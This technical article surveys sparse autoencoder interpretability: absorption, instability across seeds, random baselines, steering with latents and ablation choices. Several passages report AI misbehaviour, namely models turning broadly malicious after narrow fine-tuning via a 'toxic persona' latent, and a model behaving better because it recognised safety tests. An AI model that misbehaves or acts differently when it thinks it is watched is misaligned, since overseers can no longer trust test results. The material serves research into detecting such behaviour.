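Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the second has a smaller penalty. It only requires latent 1 to be inactive on "short". An encoder vector of s − t achieves this because it gives 1 on other S-words and 0 on "short". Latent 1's decoder vector is still exactly s, so its direction doesn't show that the latent fails to activate on "short".

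Chanin and colleagues call this absorption and proved that it lowers the loss for features in a hierarchy. They also trained SAEs with four latents on artificial data with four features. The SAEs recovered all four features when these occurred independently, but learned the pattern in the second row when one feature occurred only with another.

They then found a real case in Gemma 2 2B, using prompts that ask for the first letter of a word. In an SAE with about 16,000 latents at layer 3, latent 6,510 appears to detect words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 0.81. The latent fires on most S-words but not on "short", although the model can spell "short" and a linear probe on the same activations classifies it correctly. Latent 1,085, which responds to variants of the word "short", fires instead.

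On "short", ablating latent 1,085 reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than ablating any other latent, even though its decoder vector has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of latent 6,510's. Latent 1,085 fires about five times as strongly as latent 6,510, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction to the residual stream. Ablating it no longer had a significant effect once the researchers had removed the part of its decoder vector that lies along the probe.

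So an inactive latent doesn't show that the information is absent, or even that the model isn't using it. A latent's label can also leave out part of what the latent writes, as "short" does for latent 1,085.

Splitting is a milder problem than absorption. In another of the Gemma SAEs, one latent fires on words starting with a lowercase "l" and another on words starting with a capital "L". A researcher who finds both can combine them without losing anything. Absorption is harder to repair because the missing cases may be scattered over many latents for particular words.

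Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. They probably undercounted, because they counted only cases where a single latent took over and the main latents were completely inactive. Their test also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma, where attention has already moved the first-letter information to the end of the prompt.

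### Do larger dictionaries converge on the right units?

If small dictionaries miss things, the obvious remedy is to train a larger one. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger SAEs approach a unique and complete list of indivisible units. They trained eight SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and inserted latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. If the smaller SAE's reconstruction error falls, the new latent adds something that was missing, and if the error rises, it duplicates something the SAE already represented.

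Testing every combination would take too long, so they classed a latent in the larger SAE as novel if its decoder vector had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every decoder vector in the smaller SAE. Lin and Liu summarise the result by saying that about a third of a larger SAE's latents are absent from a smaller one. For the two smallest SAEs, the share was 43% (657 of 1,536 latents). Adding all 657 to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10%.

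One of the novel latents fires on the phrase "make sure". On inputs where it is active, the smaller SAE's error is 0.59 higher than on other inputs, while the larger SAE's is only 0.29 higher. The model evidently has information about this phrase that the smaller dictionary can't express well, so a concept's absence from a dictionary is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

The remaining latents in the larger SAEs overlapped with latents in the smaller ones, but some resembled several at once. This suggested that larger SAEs also merge latents, as in the example with colours and shapes. To investigate, Leask and colleagues trained a "meta-SAE" on the decoder vectors of an SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four to rebuild each vector. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity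 and words that begin with a capital E.

These parts were usually recognisable. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size.

This shows that a latent with a clear label isn't necessarily indivisible, but it doesn't establish that the model itself handles Einstein as a combination of parts. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors, and its dictionary is no more unique than the original dictionary.

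### The same SAE with a different seed

Even SAEs of the same size can learn different latents. The loss has many local minima, and the random seed that sets the initial weights affects which one training reaches. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on an MLP in Pythia 160M. They used the same data in the same order and changed only the seed.

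Paulo and Belrose compared them by pairing each latent in one SAE with a unique partner in the other, choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They did this separately for encoder and decoder vectors, and counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents were shared. In SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, 30% were. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

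Shared latents were easier to interpret on average, but some unshared latents also had clear meanings. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest partner in the other SAE fired on fragments of words, often in languages other than English. A good description of a latent therefore doesn't guarantee that another run would find it.

Leask and colleagues found that 94% of latents recurred between SAEs of the same size, but they used ReLU SAEs and compared only decoder vectors. How often latents recur depends heavily on the type of SAE. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2, and also tested other designs. They called a latent stable if a similar decoder vector appeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if one appeared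 in at most 5%.

| SAE design | Average active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty on values | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The ReLU SAE was by far the most stable but reconstructed the activations least accurately. More training reduced instability in TopK SAEs only up to a point, and about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

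Stability doesn't prove that a latent is right, though. If absorption lowers the loss, every run may learn the same "starts with S" latent that fails to fire on "short". Recurrence across seeds shows that a latent doesn't depend on the seed, but it may still depend on something all the runs share, such as the loss.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents fire less often than stable ones and more often respond to surface details such as word fragments. They also matter less individually. Removing unstable latents did much less damage to reconstruction and next-word prediction than removing a quarter as many stable ones. (They chose this ratio to compensate for how rarely unstable latents fire.)

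### Subspaces that recur when latents don't

A latent can fail to recur across runs even though the SAE has found something real. Suppose a concept varies evenly around a circle, and an SAE has three latents to describe it. One run might place them at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another at 60°, 180° and 300°. By symmetry, both rebuild the circle equally well. Each latent is 60° from the nearest one in the other run, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none counts as a match. But both sets lie in the same plane, which comparing latents one at a time would not reveal.

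Gerasimov and colleagues created a similar situation with artificial data in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had directions spread over the whole space, and twenty more shared a single plane. The SAEs recovered the first eighty almost perfectly in every run. Latents for the other twenty reappeared only about a quarter of the time and matched the true features poorly.

Something like this seems to happen in GPT-2. The unstable latents from one run occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and the subspace that best described those unstable latents also described the unstable latents from other runs well. Hu and colleagues cite this as a case where the stable unit of explanation may be larger than a single feature.

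These subspaces are too large to serve as units themselves, with an effective dimension of about 60% of the residual stream's 768 dimensions. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable latent arises in this way, but their result shows that unstable latents can't be dismissed as noise.

### Latents from random models

Researchers often judge an SAE by how well a language model can describe its latents. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this measure by training SAEs on models that had learned nothing. They replaced the weights of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with random numbers of the same mean and variance. A language model then wrote a description of each sampled latent and used it to judge which marked words in a text had activated the latent.

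The scores for trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the trained version scored higher in the smallest, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores could be used to distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one. Scores fell to about chance only when Heap and colleagues gave each word a new random embedding every time it appeared.

This is probably because text is already sparse, and a random network doesn't destroy this structure. If an input is a sparse combination of word features, x = Dz, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but keeps the sparse values z, so an SAE can still find latents for particular words. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks can make their inputs sparser, but leave open which effect matters more.

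The latents themselves did differ. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while in random models they responded to only one or a few words at every depth. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score can't be used as evidence that the latents reflect something the model learned. Given the difference in latents, they don't conclude that SAEs on trained models find nothing of interest.

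Stability across seeds is better evidence that a latent belongs to the model than a good description is. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, many latents still had good descriptions, but the share of stable latents fell sharply.

### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and randomised part of the dictionary instead. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma 2 2B, freezing either the encoder or the decoder vectors at their random starting values. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, each decoder vector could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

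| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained (JumpReLU) | 85% | 79% | 58% | 60% |
| Interpretability score (BatchTopK) | 0.90 | 0.88 | not given | not given |
| Accuracy of the best single latent as a probe (BatchTopK) | 0.70 | not given | 0.70 | 0.65 |

The soft-frozen version came close to the fully trained SAE, and did about as well on a test of editing facts. But its vectors are less random than they sound, because training still has a lot of room to change them in a space with 2,304 dimensions. A vector at the limit is 0.8 times its starting vector plus 0.6 times a perpendicular vector that training can set freely.

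The stricter versions are more informative. With a frozen decoder, training still determines when each latent fires, so a latent can have a clear meaning even though it writes in a random direction. With a frozen encoder, each latent responds to a random projection of the activation, and training sets only its threshold. About 30% of these latents still had interpretability scores above 0.7. Similarly, random directions in BERT had seemed to show patterns.

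The probing result is the most damaging for a standard test, because a random dictionary did as well as a trained one at supplying a single latent that predicts a concept such as a text's language or topic. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will match almost any concept by chance, so finding one good match is no evidence that the dictionary as a whole has divided the activations correctly. Both frozen versions rebuilt the activations much less accurately, however, so training clearly improves reconstruction. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on the method.

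### What the reconstruction error contains

Whatever the latents don't capture ends up in the reconstruction error. Researchers could ignore this error if it were random noise. Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, compared it with random noise in a model with three billion parameters, using an SAE that explained 86% of the variance. Replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction changed the model's predictions about three times as much as adding a random error of the same size. Gurnee had earlier measured a factor of 2 to 4.5.

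Some of the error was also predictable from the latents' values alone, which a second network used to reduce it by about 23%. Claflin takes this as evidence that models encode how concepts combine as well as which concepts are present, so that "surprise" means something different next to "birthday" than next to "diagnosis".

However, about 95% of the improvement came from the linear part of the second network. An SAE's decoder is a linear function of the latents, so a better-fitted decoder could in principle have made most of this correction. Only the remainder came from combinations of latents, which is weak support for a separate kind of encoding. The result is still a good reason not to treat the error as harmless, because an explanation that uses only latents may leave out something the model's output depends on.

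### Comparison with supervised dictionaries

Without knowing a model's true features, researchers can still ask whether an SAE does as well as a dictionary built with knowledge of the task. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, did this for the task with names in GPT-2 Small. Each sentence has three relevant attributes, which are the name that should come next, the repeated name and which of the two came first. For each value of an attribute, they computed a vector by subtracting the overall mean activation from the mean over sentences with that value. For example, the vector for Mary as the correct name is

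u(Mary) = mean activation when Mary is correct − overall mean.

The supervised dictionary approximates an activation as the overall mean plus one vector for each attribute. If an attribute isn't linearly represented in the activations, its vectors shrink to zero as the number of sentences grows, so the method doesn't produce spurious features for it.

They tested the dictionaries in two ways. First, they replaced the activations in parts of the known circuit with the reconstructions and checked whether the model could still do the task. Second, they kept only the mean activation plus the reconstruction error. If the model still preferred the right name, the error must contain information that the dictionary missed. A good dictionary passes both tests, but many SAE evaluations use only the first.

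SAEs trained on the task's sentences or on general web text contained interpretable latents for the task in both cases. Some newer designs trained on the task's sentences were about as good as the supervised dictionary at changing an attribute. This rules out the most pessimistic reading of the random baselines, that SAE latents have no connection to the model's computation. But Makelov and colleagues designed the tests so that a dictionary could pass even if its directions differed from those of the supervised dictionary, and SAEs tended to split a single concept into many latents. An SAE can therefore capture what matters for a task without dividing it up the way a person or the model would.

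The supervised dictionary depends on the attributes the researchers chose, so it is not the ground truth either. They had good reasons for these three, which came from earlier work on the circuit. The other sets they tried did no better, and a more flexible one learned to approximate the same vectors.

### The case for dictionaries that aren't unique

Lin and Liu argue that if no canonical set of units exists, an SAE's decomposition is arbitrary up to a rotation, and attributing behaviour to individual latents is unjustified. The experiments with seeds don't support a conclusion this strong. If every rotation were equally good, independent runs would rarely produce the same latent, but about half the latents in the TopK SAEs on GPT-2 appeared in nearly every run. These stable latents also accounted for most of the reconstruction.

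Many latents also recur in dictionaries of different sizes. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that 72.6% of the latents in an SAE with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger dictionary tested. But agreement between seeds fell as SAEs grew, from 91.8% with 512 latents to 54.5% with 32,768. Researchers can use recurrence to choose which latents to trust. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several SAEs, kept those most likely to recur and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. This dictionary explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE.

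SAE dictionaries are also useful for finding concepts that nobody thought to look for, because they produce thousands of candidates without labels. A probe or a supervised dictionary needs someone to name the concept in advance. The advantage of SAEs mostly disappears when the concept is already known. In the study by Chanin and colleagues, no SAE latent matched a linear probe at recognising first letters. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe how stronger baselines reduced the apparent lead of SAEs in classification.

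A description doesn't have to be unique to be useful. Paulo and Belrose regard an SAE as one practical way of dividing up activation space, and Leask and colleagues suggest choosing the dictionary size that works best for the task. When they tested how well a single latent predicted a concept, the best size varied between datasets. This is a good defence of using latents to form hypotheses or to describe a set of activations compactly. It doesn't support checking a model for safety by listing everything the model represents, because that would require a complete dictionary.

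## What does steering with a dictionary latent show?

Researchers often test a hypothesis about a latent by turning the latent up and watching what the model does. In 2024, Anthropic did this with a latent that fires on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and its model Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. The latent's label describes what activates its encoder, but the experiment adds a multiple of its decoder direction. Steering therefore tests the direction, and concluding that the latent is the model's own unit for the bridge requires further evidence.

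### Editing a latent moves the activation along its decoder direction

With the decoder vectors as the columns of a matrix D, an activation is h = b + Dz + e. To steer, researchers change the latents' values from z to z′ and keep the reconstruction error e, which Lamsiyah and colleagues write as

h′ = b + Dz′ + e = h + D(z′ − z).

If only latent i changes, from zᵢ to a, this becomes

h′ = h + (a − zᵢ)dᵢ.

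The encoder affects this edit only through zᵢ. Where the latent is inactive, zᵢ is zero and the edit adds a·dᵢ, so a second latent with the same decoder vector and a different encoder would give the same result. At high strengths the encoder hardly matters even where the latent is active. If a is ten times the highest value seen in training, the edit adds dᵢ multiplied by between nine and ten times that value on any input within the usual range. Researchers can also set a to a negative value. A ReLU latent is never negative, so this edit doesn't correspond to any state of the latent, but it still subtracts a multiple of dᵢ from the activation.

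We have good reason to expect a latent's label to match its direction. If the rest of the SAE is held fixed, the best decoder vector points along the average of the part of the activation that the other latents don't reconstruct, weighted by the latent's value. The vector therefore resembles a difference in means between inputs where the latent fires and inputs where it doesn't. Adding it to an activation adds roughly what is usually present when the latent fires.

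Some experiments replace h with the edited reconstruction, b + Dz′, which also deletes the error. Suppose h is (2, 1), the offset b is zero, and the latent has decoder vector (1, 0) and value 2, so the error is (0, 1). Raising the latent to 5 gives (5, 1) if the experiment keeps the error and (5, 0) if it deletes the error. A later layer that depends only on the second coordinate would respond to the second edit, and an experimenter might attribute to the latent an effect that its decoder vector can't produce. Replacing h with the unedited reconstruction, where z′ = z, shows how much of an effect comes from deleting the error.

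Keeping the error doesn't guarantee that only one latent changes. In the triangle from the first section, let feature 1 be active alone, so that h is (1, 0), and set latent 2 to 2. The new activation is (0, 1.73). Running the encoder on it gives 1.5 for latent 2, not 2, and latent 1 drops from 1 to 0, so the experimenter has unintentionally removed feature 1 while turning up feature 2.

### The Golden Gate Bridge latent

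Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. The Golden Gate Bridge latent comes from the largest SAE, which has about 34 million latents. They fixed this latent at ten times its highest value in the SAE's training data, at every token, and left the SAE's reconstruction error unchanged. They compared the steered model's answer with the unsteered model's answer to the same prompt, not with the effect of setting a random latent equally high.

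A random control matters less here than usual, because a large random edit might well produce nonsense but is very unlikely to make a model talk about one particular bridge. The team had also chosen the label by looking at texts that activate the latent, and then steered on a prompt where the latent was inactive. Steering therefore tested a prediction based on the label in new circumstances, and the prediction was correct.

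Templeton and colleagues call such results compelling evidence that their interpretations match how the model uses the latents. This goes further than the experiment does, because a latent at ten times its maximum is not in ordinary use. They typically needed values outside the observed range to get interesting results, and extreme values, such as 100 times the maximum, made the model repeat one token indefinitely. They suspect that large values are necessary because a concept normally activates several related latents, while steering changes only one. This is plausible, but it would also mean that the latent accounts for only part of the model's usual response to the concept. (Activations this far from natural ones may also open routes that the model doesn't normally use.)

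The label fits the latent's strongest activations much better than its typical ones. Robert Aizi, in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), points out that the median text on which the latent fires is "irrelevant" to the bridge by Anthropic's own scoring. The latent also fires, more weakly, on other bridges and tourist attractions. Templeton and colleagues had already argued that the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most. They also found that, in every language they tried, the latent had a higher average activation than any other on the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge. Weak activation, however, doesn't justify inferring that the text is about the bridge.

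Anthropic's public announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, describes the latent in yet another way, as a specific combination of neurons. "Combination" is at least better than "neuron", because 82% of the latents that Templeton and colleagues sampled from their smallest SAE had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer. But the description leaves out the latent's threshold, and a direction in the residual stream is not simply a combination of MLP neurons, because attention blocks also write to the stream.

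Steering two other latents comes closer to showing what they ordinarily do. One fires on functions that add numbers, including those that do so by calling another function. It was among the ten latents with the highest estimated effect on the output when the model worked out the result of code containing an addition. With this latent set to five times its maximum, the model was given code that multiplies 1 by 2. It answered 3 and explained that the function returns a sum. This steering result is more convincing because separate evidence indicates that the latent contributes when the model really has to add.

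The other latent fires on many kinds of bugs in Python, C and Scheme but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. Setting it to three times its maximum made the model invent an error message for correct code. Setting it to minus five times its maximum made the model predict the output that faulty code would have given without the bug. Effects from both raising and lowering the latent are harder to explain as general damage to the model than an effect from only one of these changes.

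Templeton and colleagues also took seven latents that had worked for steering and compared them with steering by a difference in means. They calculated each difference from only one or two examples with the concept and a similar number without it. The two methods did about equally well for gender bias and agreement, but only the latents worked for the other five concepts, which included secrecy, sycophancy and code errors. The comparison favours the latents because the team picked cases where latents had succeeded and gave the other method very little data. They acknowledge that a difference in means might do as well or better with more examples. The result mostly shows that, once somebody has trained the SAE, using a latent can save the work of collecting examples.

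### OpenAI's persona latents

A bridge is easy to recognise in a model's answers, but "misalignment" is much broader, so it is harder to rule out that an edit causes it by disturbing the model in some general way. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied models that, after fine-tuning on narrow bad examples such as insecure code or wrong advice on car maintenance, start to give malicious answers to unrelated questions.

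They trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o. On 44 test prompts, they compared each latent's average value before and after fine-tuning and took 1,000 latents whose values had risen. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each latent in turn, adding a multiple of the latent's decoder vector at every token. They adjusted the strength for each latent so that at most 10% of answers were incoherent, and kept the ten latents that caused the most misalignment.

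The best known of these latents is latent 10, the "toxic persona". The texts that activate it most are mainly quotations from morally questionable characters, and steering GPT-4o with it made the model answer like a comically evil character. Subtracting its decoder vector made the misaligned models less misaligned. The subtraction result is more informative because Wang and colleagues had selected the ten latents for causing misalignment in GPT-4o, and the best ten of 1,000 would look impressive even if some had scored well partly by chance.

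They mainly compare the steering effects with the unsteered model. They used random latents in a separate comparison, which found that the decoder vectors of the misalignment latents are more similar to one another than those of random latents are. A fair random control for steering would need the same tuning as the latent being tested. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), a follow-up on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, chooses the steering strength that produces the most misalignment while keeping incoherence at or below 10%. If researchers tune a persona latent this way but give a random latent a fixed strength, part of the difference between their effects may come from the tuning.

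Subtracting a fixed multiple of the decoder vector also differs from ablating the latent. Suppose the toxic persona latent has the value 2 on one token and 0 on the next, and the experimenter subtracts 10 times its decoder vector from both. Ablation would subtract only 2 times the vector from the first token and leave the second unchanged. Steering subtracts five times as much from the first and also changes the second, where the latent is inactive. The extra subtraction may itself improve the model's behavior, so the improvement doesn't establish how much of the original misalignment came from the latent's activity.

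Wang and colleagues argue that GPT-4o learns many personas in pretraining and that narrow fine-tuning amplifies the bad ones. They have evidence for this besides steering. The rise in latent 10's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in their set. The rise was noticeable even when only 5% of the training data was bad, although those models still scored zero on the misalignment test. Misaligned reasoning models also sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning.

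Steering with a single latent never reproduced a fine-tuned model's whole pattern of misbehaviour. Steering with the toxic persona latent led to more illegal recommendations but not to more factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm latent did produce factual errors. Wang and colleagues say they have a limited understanding of how the latents affect behaviour, and suggest that improving it may require analysing circuits. These gaps matter less for a warning system, which only requires the latent's value to rise reliably when a model is going wrong.

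### Suppressing awareness of being tested

Safety tests are less informative if a model behaves well because it recognises them as tests. For its Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card (2025), Anthropic suppressed latents and other directions linked to this evaluation awareness. Misaligned behaviour became more common in some tests, but the model still did at least as well as earlier models on most safety measures. Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness was partly responsible for the model's unusually good behaviour.

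The experiment is a useful safety test whether or not the latents are the model's own units. If an edit makes a model misbehave, the model was capable of that misbehaviour, which its developers might otherwise have missed. It is harder to establish why the edit had this effect. A direction associated with tests might also represent general suspicion or caution, and removing caution could make a model behave worse even if its beliefs about being tested made no difference.

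Random latents are a good control for general damage, but they wouldn't rule out this explanation, because few of them would relate to caution. A better control would be to suppress latents for caution unrelated to testing. If suppressing these had as large an effect, the result would be little evidence about evaluation awareness in particular.

### Labels from inputs and labels from outputs

All three cases rely on some agreement between what activates a latent and what its decoder vector does. Gur-Arieh and co-workers (2025) distinguish input-oriented descriptions, which predict what texts will activate the latent, from output-oriented descriptions, which predict how the latent will change what the model writes.

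An output-oriented description that takes little compute is a list of the words whose output vectors align best with the decoder vector. Wang and colleagues list these words for their ten latents. The list for a latent that fires on scathing reviews includes "miserable", "pathetic" and "dreadful", which fit. The list for one that fires on sarcastic bad advice includes "align", "preferably" and "mission", which have no obvious connection to sarcasm, though this latent was among the strongest at producing misalignment. The SAE is in the middle of the model, so half the layers still process the edit, and a direct comparison with the output vectors doesn't account for what those layers do.

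The latents that fire most strongly on a text are also often not the ones that most affect the next word. On two example prompts, Templeton and colleagues measured how much ablating each latent changed the output. This effect had a correlation of only 0.12 with the latent's activity, compared with 0.81 for an estimate based on gradients.

Arad and co-workers (2025) used the distinction to choose latents. They gave each latent an input score, for how well it captures patterns in the input, and an output score, based on how changing it alters the model's next-token predictions. Few latents scored highly on both, and steering worked much better after they discarded latents with low output scores.

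An engineer who only wants to control a model could stop looking for latents with clear labels. In *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Morise (2026) combines the decoder vectors of many latents into one steering vector, choosing them so that the latents' firing rates should move towards those measured on a target set of texts. Morise used this method to make Llama 3.1 8B ask one of seven kinds of question about a topic, such as a question about causes or about alternatives. It beat an earlier SAE method on six of the seven kinds and a written instruction on most. But the steering vector is a direction built from many latents, so its success is not evidence for the label of any one of them.

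### AxBench and the reply to it

The best-known evidence against steering with latents comes from AxBench, a benchmark by Wu and co-workers (2025). It asks a model to follow ordinary instructions, such as writing a poem, while an intervention tries to bring in some concept, such as baseball. A second language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

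3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept),

which is zero if any of the three ratings is zero. A model that talks about baseball and forgets the poem gets nothing.

SAEs did worse than a set of simple baselines, and asking for the concept in the prompt beat every method that edits activations. Prompting has a large advantage because developers train models to follow instructions. The comparison with the other baselines is stronger evidence against SAEs, because those baselines include LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights.

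Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that much of the problem lay in the labels. AxBench took its labels from Neuronpedia, a public website where language models had described each latent. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched latents to the tags that people give their posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums. They used SAEs with about 131,000 latents on two layers of Gemma 2 9B.

1. For each post, measure the share of tokens on which a latent fires. The latent predicts a tag if this share is above a threshold.
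2. Score every pair of latent and tag with a version of F1 that adjusts for how common the tag is and penalises false alarms heavily.
3. Drop tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with a low output score, and keep the 50 best pairs.
4. Choose a steering strength separately for each latent, using some of the test instructions to set it and others to measure the result.

The second step penalizes false alarms heavily. With the paper's settings, one false alarm counts as much as ten missed posts for a tag that appears on 1% of posts. The penalty is this high because people often leave out tags for topics that a post mentions only in passing. The method therefore favors a latent that fires only on posts about baseball, even if it misses many of them.

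On several forums, latents labelled in this way scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline, but below prompting. In one answer, steering with a latent for "alcohol" left the French for "good evening" correct but added a reminder to drink responsibly. To check that the rest of the set-up was not responsible for the gain, 100 random latents were also tested with their Neuronpedia labels, and these scored about as poorly as AxBench had reported.

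The method kept most of its improvement without the output score, when it used only information about what activates the encoder. Jørgensen and Hansen find this surprising, since a correlation between a latent and a topic doesn't guarantee any effect on the output. This result suggests that input-based labels predict steering fairly well when a latent matches a topic closely enough, which weakens the case for treating detection and production as separate functions. Arad and co-workers may have found a larger gap between the two because they looked at latents in general, not at those that match a popular topic unusually well.

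Some of the gain comes from choosing latents that are easier to steer with rather than from the new labels, since the selected latents did better than random ones even when both kept their Neuronpedia labels. AxBench tests how well a method can produce a given concept, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen start with a dictionary and keep the concepts it handles best. They also tuned the strength for each latent, and they report that AxBench used a single strength for all.

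The comparison with LoRA is weaker still, because the reply reuses the LoRA score from AxBench instead of running LoRA on the new concepts. Prompting also scored higher on these concepts, perhaps because a tag such as "baseball" is simpler than a long description written by a language model. LoRA might have improved for the same reason. The reply therefore shows that AxBench underestimated what latents can do, but not that they match LoRA when both are tested on the same concepts.

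The judge may also have been too strict. When a latent for Spain made the model write a comment in Spanish inside some code, the judge gave the output no credit for the concept. Jørgensen and Hansen don't recommend using latents for practical steering, and they call such steering "controlled damage" to the model. They think steering is more useful in research as a check on labels, because a label that fits only the quirks of one dataset is unlikely to predict what happens when someone increases the latent's activation.

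### A difference of means against its SAE version

The benchmark CLaS-Bench (Gurgurov et al., 2026) tests whether steering can make a model answer in a chosen language. Its score combines the answer's relevance with whether it is in the right language. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that a plain difference of means in the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B scored 84.5, compared with 42.3 for a difference of means computed with an SAE.

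Algebra suggests one possible reason for the gap. Let Δ stand for the difference between the average over texts in the target language and the average over other texts. Since h = b + Dz + e,

Δh = DΔz + Δe.

If the SAE version decodes the whole difference in the latents' values, it steers with DΔz and leaves out Δe. At the same layer and on the same texts, the two vectors would then differ only by Δe, the information about the language that the SAE failed to reconstruct. A large gap in their scores would mean that this information matters a great deal.

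The published scores can't confirm this, because the plain version worked best at layer 20 and the SAE version at layer 25. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that the SAE version's worse result can't be attributed to the SAE itself, because the available layers and the way the benchmark selected settings also differed. For someone who wants a model to answer in Finnish and has examples of Finnish, the comparison still favours the simpler method.

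### What follows from success and failure

Successful steering with a latent shows that adding its decoder direction at the strength used changes the model's behaviour in the way described. It also supports the latent's label if researchers chose the label beforehand and the behaviour is specific, as with the Golden Gate Bridge latent. Steering doesn't establish that the latent causes the behaviour in an unsteered model. To test that, researchers need to edit the latent on inputs where it fires and keep it within its ordinary range of values. Successful steering also doesn't show that the latent is special, since a difference-in-means direction sometimes works equally well and another SAE may divide the same activations differently.

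A failure to steer is harder to interpret because it has many possible causes. The label may be wrong, the strength badly chosen or the layer too late, or the latent may detect the concept without doing much to produce it. In the Gemma results, SAEs for the same model seemed to steer poorly with one set of latents and labels and fairly well with another, so the earlier, poor result was not evidence that the model lacks usable directions for such concepts.

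Results on Llama 3.1 8B support the same conclusion. Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer it well with a public set of SAEs. But Morise steered the same model with latents from a different SAE, and a plain difference of means controlled the language of its output in CLaS-Bench. Directions in the model's activations can therefore steer it, and the failure was specific to the dictionary, the labels or the way Jørgensen and Hansen combined them.

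## Which ablations and interventions support which claim?

Steering adds something to a model's activations. To test whether a model relies on a unit, researchers more often remove the unit's contribution. This requires putting another value in its place, and the choice of that value can determine the result.

### What to put in a unit's place

For all three units, ablation replaces the unit's value with some number a:

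- neuron k: h + (a − hₖ)eₖ
- direction d: h + (a − d·h)d
- latent i: h + (a − zᵢ)dᵢ

The ablations in the first section were zero ablations, which set a to 0. Mean ablation sets a to the unit's average over a dataset, and resample ablation sets it to the unit's value on another input drawn at random. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed optimal ablation, which sets a to the constant that keeps the model's predictions closest to the original ones on average. They find this constant by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

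Suppose a neuron's value h is 4 on sentences with a singular subject and 6 on sentences with a plural one, and the two are equally common. In one model, later layers compute h − 5, which is −1 for singular and +1 for plural. In another, they compute the distance between h and 5, which is 1 for both. The table shows the average squared change in the computed value after each ablation.

| Ablation | Value used | Later layers compute h − 5 | Later layers compute the distance from 5 |
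|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 26 | 16 |
| Mean | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Resample | 4 or 6 at random | 2 | 0 |
| Optimal | 5 in the first model, 4 or 6 in the second | 1 | 0 |

In the first model, zero ablation gives an output of −5 on every sentence, as if every subject were extremely singular. Mean ablation gives 0, which favours neither singular nor plural. Removing the constant 5, which carries no information about the subject, accounts for 25 of the 26 in the first row. Mean ablation can also mislead. In the second model, the output is the same whether the neuron's value is 4 or 6, but setting it to the mean, 5, changes the output because the neuron never takes that value.

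Li and Janson divide the damage from ablation into deletion, which is the loss of information, and spoofing, which is the harm done by a misleading replacement value. Any replacement that doesn't depend on the input deletes everything the unit carried, so damage beyond that of the optimal constant, the one that does the least damage, must come from spoofing. They ablated attention heads and MLP blocks in GPT-2 Small on the task with names. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. Most of the damage the other three methods did to that component's function therefore came from spoofing.

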